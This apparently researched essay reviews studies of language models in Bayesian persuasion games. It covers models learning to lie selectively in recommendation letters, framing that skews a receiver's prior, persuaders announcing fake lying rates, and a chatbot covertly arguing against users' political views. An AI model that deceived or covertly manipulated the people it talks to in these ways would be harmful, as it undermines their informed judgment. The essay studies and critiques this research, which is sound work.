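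The models reached the optimal honesty rate with both rounded signals and free text. They also learned to lie selectively, though they performed slightly worse with free text. The reinforcement learning method can't handle free text, so the free-text results were compared only with those from the rounded version.

The paper also tracks exploitability, the amount the players could gain by switching to their best responses. It is zero at an equilibrium, and it fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations with rounded signals. For comparison, the professor's best payoff in the letter game is 2/3. The measure makes sense here only if it includes the obedience penalty, because a professor at the optimum could otherwise always gain by secretly breaking the commitment and recommending everyone.

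Removing the obedience penalty changed the lying rate substantially, but dropping the revisions for vagueness made little difference. Hiding the professor's style from the employer, which removes commitment, also made little difference. This is surprising because in theory the professor gains nothing without commitment. The paper suggests that a sender who meets a series of receivers has to protect its reputation, which can replace commitment. A simpler explanation is that the penalty already forces the professor to write letters worth following, whether or not the employer sees the style instructions. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how language models behave when nothing binds the sender.

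During training, the honesty rate rose, fell and rose again. To find out why, the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of Llama 3 that its makers describe as unaligned. The honesty rate held steady, but it no longer always reached 1. The researchers conclude that alignment training causes the swings and also makes full honesty more likely. That is plausible, but the main experiments used Llama 3.1, so the two models differed in more than alignment.

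In a third setting, the same professor and employer meet repeatedly, and their strategies are small programs that write a new prompt based on the history. The professor starts out mostly honest, then finds that it benefits from lying. When the professor lies too often, the employer retaliates by ignoring the letters, and the professor settles on a fairly low lying rate. The honesty rate rises during training, but overall performance is noticeably worse than in the single-round game with free text.

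### What the convergence proof covers

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* states that its method returns an approximate equilibrium. The reasoning is sound for a finite set of prompts if the payoff estimates are accurate and each search finds the best reply. The loop must eventually stop because it runs out of new prompts to add, and neither player can then do better by switching to another prompt in the set.

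The language model that proposes replies may miss a good one, so the loop can stop even when a better prompt exists. The low exploitability score may also be too low if the same kind of search supplies the best responses. The researchers keep only the ten most-used prompts. They found that keeping far fewer hurt performance, while keeping more than 10 to 15 made almost no difference.

The letter game is also an easy test because it needs very little language. Suppose the professor has just two prompts, "report honestly" and "praise everyone", and uses each half the time. Every strong student then gets a recommendation, and so do half of the weak ones, which is the optimal scheme as long as the employer knows the odds but not which prompt the professor used. A search can therefore match the theory without discovering anything about persuasive wording. There could also be a phrase that gets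 the employer model to hire almost anyone, and an equilibrium over style prompts would not reveal it.

### Persuasion as bargaining

The repeated game led several of the same researchers to a different view of commitment, in which the professor's scheme is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that the employer can always ignore the letters, which leaves both sides with 0. The employer also gets 0 under the professor's optimal scheme, so it loses nothing by ignoring the letters, while the professor loses 2/3.

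If the professor recommends every strong student and a share *x* of the weak, with *x* at most 1/2, the professor gets (1 + 2*x*)/3 and the employer gets (1 − 2*x*)/3. The total is always 2/3, so the two sides are bargaining over how to divide it. Full disclosure (*x* = 0) divides it equally. Lin and colleagues argue that the professor's usual advantage comes largely from proposing first, which earlier work had not separated from the advantage of knowing the state. If the employer could credibly announce "I will hire only if you report honestly", the professor would get 1/3 by reporting honestly and nothing otherwise.

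They tested this with language models in 87 bargaining and persuasion settings, with 12 runs of each. They first used the 62 settings with known solutions to screen five models. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between their answers and the theory. The three chat models had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

Lin and colleagues then had the two models that passed play long-term persuasion games. When the professor always proposed, the proposer averaged 0.66 in o3's runs, almost the whole 2/3. When the players took turns proposing, the average fell to 0.49, compared with 0.40 in an equivalent bargaining game. Lin and colleagues report that 10 of 12 runs with alternating proposers ended near an equal split, which fits the bargaining average but not the persuasion average. Judging by that average and its standard deviation of 0.17,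 only about half of the persuasion runs seem to have ended in an equal split, with the proposer taking nearly everything in the rest.

Taking turns therefore weakened the proposer, but less reliably than the summary implies. Lin and colleagues also screened for models that reproduce game theory and told them to be rational and self-interested, so the results mainly show what the theory implies when a capable model works it out, not that ordinary users, or models acting for them, would bargain this way.

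### Wording that shifts the starting belief

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds wording to the theory of persuasion by separating framing from signaling. Framing is text that stays the same in every state, such as a brand's slogan. It sets the receiver's starting belief through a process that need not follow Bayes' rule. The signal depends on the state, as when a brand discounts only some products, and the receiver updates on it using Bayes' rule.

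Small changes in framing can greatly change the sender's payoff if the signaling scheme is fixed. Under the optimal scheme in the letter game, an employer who believes that exactly a third of students are strong hires everyone with a recommendation. If the employer instead believes that 33 percent are strong, it hires nobody, and the professor's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical of a broad class of schemes. They also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is NP-hard, even if the sender can induce any belief and knows exactly which belief each text produces.

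The jumps disappear if the sender can also adjust the scheme. With an employer at 33 percent, the professor recommends slightly fewer weak students and still gets about 0.66. Small errors in predicting the effect of a text therefore cause only small losses. Dütting and colleagues give an algorithm for this joint problem that does at least as well as the best obedient strategy, provided the receiver tolerates a small loss. Its running time grows somewhat faster than a polynomial, and they leave open how hard the exact problem is.

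Framing also removes a protection that receivers have in the standard model, where a Bayesian receiver with the right prior can never do worse on average by listening to the sender. Suppose the professor's description of the university manipulates the employer's prior, so that the employer believes 40 percent of students are strong when the true share is a third. The professor can now recommend two thirds of the weak students, and gets a payoff of 7/9. The employer expects to break even but loses 1/9 per student on average.

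Dütting and colleagues combine language models with the standard linear program to search for good framings. One model writes a text, another predicts what a particular audience would believe after reading it, and a third scores the text's truthfulness. The linear program finds the best signaling scheme for the predicted belief, and the method multiplies the resulting payoff by the truthfulness score. The first model receives this score with an explanation and tries again.

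The paper's first version, which used GPT-4o-mini, applied the method to a clothing campaign and to a realtor's pitch to two buyers (a single hiker and a mother of three). In a test, people's reactions went in the predicted direction but were weaker and more varied than the model's.

The current version uses newer models and a real Patagonia slogan and product description, with the brand's name changed. The target audience is fashion-conscious shoppers, who might see the clothes as trendy or functional, and as durable or not. To check the predicted beliefs, the researchers asked 55 people recruited online to compare the four combinations in pairs and say which one the target shoppers would find more likely, then converted the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's predictions were very close to the human average. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the combinations in the same order but gave less accurate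 probabilities, which had little effect on the brand's calculated payoff. Both models' answers varied less than people's.

Starting from Patagonia's text, both models then found versions with higher scores. Claude made bolder changes and scored higher than GPT-5.2. The scores relied on GPT-5.2's predictions of the audience's beliefs, which were compared with human judgments only for the original text. A search that keeps the highest-scoring text tends to favor texts whose effect the predictor overestimates, so predictions that closely matched people's judgments of the original may not match them for the winning text. The participants also judged how other shoppers would see the clothes, and made no purchases. The study therefore supports using a model to estimate an audience's beliefs about an ordinary advertisement, but gives much weaker evidence that the optimized text would sell more clothes.

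## Experiments that measure how well language models persuade

An experiment tests Bayesian persuasion if the receiver knows how the sender's messages depend on the state, and if researchers set the odds of each state and the payoffs so they can calculate the sender's best scheme. The letter game in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* comes close to meeting both conditions. Most larger experiments fail at least one of them and measure persuasion in general, meaning whether a message influences its audience.

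### A benchmark of debate claims

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for 475 claims from debate websites, a Reddit forum and an earlier persuasion dataset. Another model, the receiver, rated its support for each claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). The receiver's prompt described it as a Bayesian decision-maker and included a warning that the sender wanted to influence it. The persuasion gain is the average rise in the rating.

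With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 did best of the seven senders, gaining 0.23 points in one round of argument and 1.27 in three. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 and GPT-4o gained 0.62. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Cheng and You conclude that larger models persuade better, but over three rounds the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained only 0.44 and the 8-billion-parameter one gained 0.42.

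They also used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it when the receiver ended up more supportive. This raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained sender also did better against two receivers that it had not met in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But changing the receiver had a much larger effect than training the sender:

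| Sender | Llama-3.1-8B as receiver (1 round / 3 rounds) | Qwen2.5-7B as receiver (1 / 3) | Mistral-7B as receiver (1 / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 1.21 / 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained (better of two methods on most scores) | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 1.45 / 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.71 / 1.06 | 1.48 / 1.81 |

Even the untrained 3B sender gained 1.21 points in one round against Mistral, almost as much as DeepSeek-R1 gained in three rounds against Llama. The receiver also changes how the senders compare. The trained 3B model gained less than a third as much as DeepSeek-R1 over three rounds against Llama, but matched it in one round against Qwen.

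Cheng and You interpret two patterns as further support for the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim, and larger models varied their messages more from round to round. Neither pattern is specific to Bayesian persuasion. Gains could also depend on initial confidence in this way if the receiver simply gave way to confident arguments, and a sender can vary its wording without changing how much it reveals.

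### How far a Bayesian receiver could move

Bayes plausibility can be used to check whether these receivers behave like Bayesians. Suppose each claim deserves some level of support between 1 and 7, and the receiver chooses its rating to minimize the expected squared distance from that level. Its best rating is then the mean of its beliefs about the level. A Bayesian's mean belief stays the same on average, so the expected gain in support is zero, regardless of the sender's skill or the number of rounds.

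Rounding to whole numbers can add a little to the measured gain. A receiver with an estimate of 3.49 reports 3, but if its estimate rises to 3.5, it reports 4. Rounding can raise the final rating by at most half a point and lower the first by at most half a point, so the gain from rounding on any claim stays below 1. If the initial estimates are spread evenly between whole numbers, the average gain from rounding over many claims is at most 0.5. DeepSeek-R1's one-round gain of 0.23 against Llama is within that limit, but its three-round gain of 1.27 and every gain against Mistral exceed it.

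This conclusion depends on how the receiver chooses its rating, and Cheng and You do not specify a particular loss function. If the receiver cared only about picking the right side, it might answer only 1 or 7. The letter game would then allow a gain of 4 points, because a sender could move the receiver from always answering 1 to answering 7 two thirds of the time. However, the prompt asks for a level of support, which fits the first interpretation better.

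The calculation also assumes that the receiver starts with accurate expectations about the claims and the arguments for them. A Bayesian receiver that had underrated most of the 475 claims could rightly become more supportive of them. In the benchmark, the sender always argues in favor. Having it also argue against the same claims would help to distinguish a receiver that had underrated them from one that simply complies, since the first receiver's support should not fall by as much as it rose.

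The sender also has no signaling scheme that the receiver knows, and there is no theoretical optimum to compare its score with. The benchmark therefore measures persuasion in general, even though it uses Bayesian terms.

### Announcing how often the sender would lie

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* stays closer to the theory by giving each scenario a prior and payoffs. In one example, Alice wants Bob, a traditional farmer, to try vertical farming, which has an 80 percent chance of success. Bob would gain 1 if it succeeded and lose 5 if it failed. Without more information, he would lose 0.2 on average by accepting, so he should refuse.

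The persuader describes itself as a mixture of an honest type, which recommends only good options, and a dishonest type, which recommends everything. It might tell the receiver to assume that it lies 80 percent of the time when the option is bad. If *p* is the probability that the option is good, a receiver who believes the announcement should accept a recommendation only if

```
lying rate ≤ (p × gain from a good option) / ((1 − p) × loss from a bad one)
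```

For Bob, the limit is 0.8/(0.2 × 5), or 80 percent. In the letter game it is 50 percent. If the professor announced 80 percent there, then out of 300 students, the professor would recommend all 100 strong ones and 160 of the 200 weak ones. The employer's belief that a recommended student is strong would be 100/260, or about 0.38. That is below the one half the employer needs to hire, so it would not hire the recommended students.

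The researchers tested two versions of the method, one with explicit calculations and one with the same argument in everyday language. They compared these with a simple persuasion prompt and a stronger one that used emotional appeals and other rhetoric. In one setting, the persuader saw the full set of numbers and the receiver saw its own payoffs. In the other, both had to infer this information from the story. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the receiver accepted, averaged over five receiver models, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader.

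| Message | Numbers provided | Numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Announced lying rate, with calculations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Announced lying rate, in everyday language | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Simple persuasion | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Rhetorical persuasion | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The large advantage in the first column is due in large part to the experiment's design. The prompt for simple persuasion forbids the persuader to add any benefits of the proposal, and the researchers chose payoffs that make accepting a losing choice without further information, so a careful receiver should refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 15 percent of these messages and GPT-5 accepted 33 percent, while the tiny Gemma-3-1B accepted 98 percent. When the models had to infer the numbers, the version with calculations barely beat the baselines. These models have also been superseded.

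In half of the tests, the receiver's prompt also explained Bayesian persuasion. In the setting with numbers provided, that prompt included the letter game, its solution, and the statement that the company does best by following the recommendation. This may have taught the receiver to accept recommendations as well as to calculate.

To test whether the reasoning itself mattered, the researchers compared correct arithmetic with two altered versions, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both persuader and receiver. One version contained mistakes, and the other kept the chain of calculations but made the numbers refer to things irrelevant to the decision. When receivers were told about Bayesian persuasion, the success rates were 0.80 for correct arithmetic, 0.75 for irrelevant and 0.56 for incorrect. Receivers without that explanation accepted less often, at rates of 0.55, 0.47 and 0.26 respectively.

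The models clearly noticed mistakes. But the five-point gap between correct and irrelevant arithmetic could be chance, with only 100 scenarios for each. The researchers attribute more of the effect to the authority of calculations than to correct Bayesian reasoning.

Another test increased the loss from a bad outcome. When the loss tripled, success with explicit calculations fell from 0.96 to 0.31, as expected if receivers weigh their payoffs, but success with everyday language fell only from 0.58 to 0.50. In a separate set of 9,720 conversations, receivers of the everyday version underestimated the persuader's announced lying rate by about 9 percentage points on average. The vague wording apparently made the persuader seem more honest than its announcement implied.

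### Whether to believe the announcement

Even if Bob, the receiver, understands the announced lying rate, it helps him only if it is true. The sample scenario lists the odds of success but not whether the option is good, and Alice, the persuader, is always told to seek acceptance. If Alice recommends the option every time, the real lying rate is 100 percent, and Bob loses 0.2 on average by accepting, whatever rate Alice announces.

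The researchers accept that a single conversation cannot make the announcement fully credible. They argue that a claim of complete honesty sounds like spam, while admitting to a high lying rate builds trust because it looks like a concession. But the admission is still cheap talk, and a dishonest persuader can make it just as easily.

In the paper's pilot study of 30 scenarios, success fell from 0.97 to 0.33 when receivers reasoned skeptically about the persuader's strategy, and recovered only to 0.57 when the persuader addressed their doubts. The method therefore works best on receivers who do not question whether the announcement is true, but a rational receiver would question it. The experiment uses the priors and payoffs of Bayesian persuasion, but because the persuader does not commit to a strategy, it mainly tests whether a Bayesian argument persuades models.

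*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Participants discussed a policy with a GPT-5.6 model acting on behalf of a campaign, and one version of the disclosure quoted part of the model's persuasion instructions. This is only indirect evidence that candor can make a persuader less effective, because disclosing an intent to persuade differs from announcing a lying rate.

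### People as judges

Both benchmark studies included people, but neither measured whether the models changed those people's minds. Cheng and You recruited 45 online annotators to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The annotators judged whether Llama had changed its view in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. They approved of the direction in 77 percent of cases in the first round and 85 percent in the third, and rated the size of the change at about 5 out of 7.

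Those answers suggest that Llama's reactions looked sensible to readers. They don't show that the annotators would have reacted the same way, or that Llama updated by Bayes' rule, which can't be checked without knowing how strong the evidence was. The annotators also didn't assess Mistral, the receiver with the most suspicious gains.

For *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, 25 AI researchers, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of messages and chose the better one for persuasiveness, emotional resonance, credibility, logic and fluency. The paper reports a 63 percent preference for the Bayesian methods, but this figure includes comparisons between the two Bayesian versions, which a Bayesian message always wins. Without those comparisons, the preference is about 55 percent. Judges favored the Bayesian messages for persuasiveness (61 percent), credibility (60 percent) and logic (69 percent),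 but slightly favored the baselines for emotional resonance and fluency. These results are modest evidence that technically trained readers find such messages convincing, but they are not evidence that those readers would accept the offer.

### Simulating the ways people depart from Bayes' rule

If people don't update like Bayesians, a sender that practices on Bayesian receivers may learn the wrong scheme. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave model receivers explicit rules for making human-like errors. One of these, Grether's α–β model, changes the weight of the prior and the evidence:

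```
posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β
```

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in one state than in the other. Under Bayes' rule, the exponents α and β both equal 1. If α is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to the prior, and if β is below 1, it gives too little weight to the evidence.

In the letter game, the prior odds are 1/2, and a recommendation under the optimal scheme has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is just enough for a Bayesian employer to hire. An employer with β = 1/2 reaches odds of only about 0.71, or a belief of 0.41, and hires nobody. To persuade this employer, the professor can recommend at most a quarter of the weak students, which cuts the professor's payoff from 2/3 to 1/2. An employer with α = 1/2 and β = 1 is easier to persuade, and the professor can recommend about 71 percent of the weak students.

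Cheng and colleagues tested such rules on criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model divided each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength, and crowdworkers' judgments largely agreed with its annotations. Another model played the court and saw the evidence in three rounds, without the ratings. A fixed script put either the prosecution's or the defense's strongest evidence first. Because the court eventually saw all the evidence, this part of the study tests how receivers update, not how well a sender chooses what to reveal.

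Larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions, but the order of the evidence affected convictions in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow. This happened even when the models were prompted to use Bayes' rule. The models gave too little weight to weak evidence that arrived after strong evidence, much as people often do.

Prompts could also produce specific errors. After the first round of evidence favoring the prosecution, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 56 percent of cases when prompted to use Bayes' rule, 7 percent with a rule that pulls beliefs back toward a reference point, and 88 percent with a rule that overreacts to evidence. Not every large model responded as intended. GPT-OSS-120B's conviction rate rose from 94 to 98 percent with the rule that should have made it more cautious.

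Small models followed the rules less reliably, so the researchers trained three of them with a reward for matching the formula's belief. On parameter values outside the training range, their average error fell by 26.5 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.237 to 0.175 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. That error is still large for a persuasion game, because a tiny change in belief can reverse the decision.

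Training senders against a mixture of receivers, instead of only Bayesian ones, increased the average change in belief by 2.5 to 12 percent, including when the senders argued with GPT-5-mini. This supports training on varied audiences, but the test audience was a model rather than people.

The researchers also compared the models' decisions with real verdicts in 56,623 Old Bailey cases. For each court session, they fitted α and β to the verdicts and put the values into the prompt. Among stronger models, this improved the match with the real verdicts by roughly 4.7 to 9.1 percent over a prompt describing the judge's persona. The result shows that the formula can usefully summarize a court's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasons as the court did, because the fitted prompt had the advantage of information drawn from the verdicts.

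### Persuading people directly

Experiments in which models talk to people measure real changes in opinion and behavior, but they test persuasion in general rather than Bayesian persuasion specifically, because there is no agreed prior or known signaling scheme. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted views on UK policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. Five to ten months later, its effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People were poor at detecting false claims, which makes it doubtful that they discount a sender's messages as the theory requires. Large effects in a dedicated conversation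 don't necessarily carry over to everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people in which, whenever an economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on it. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.
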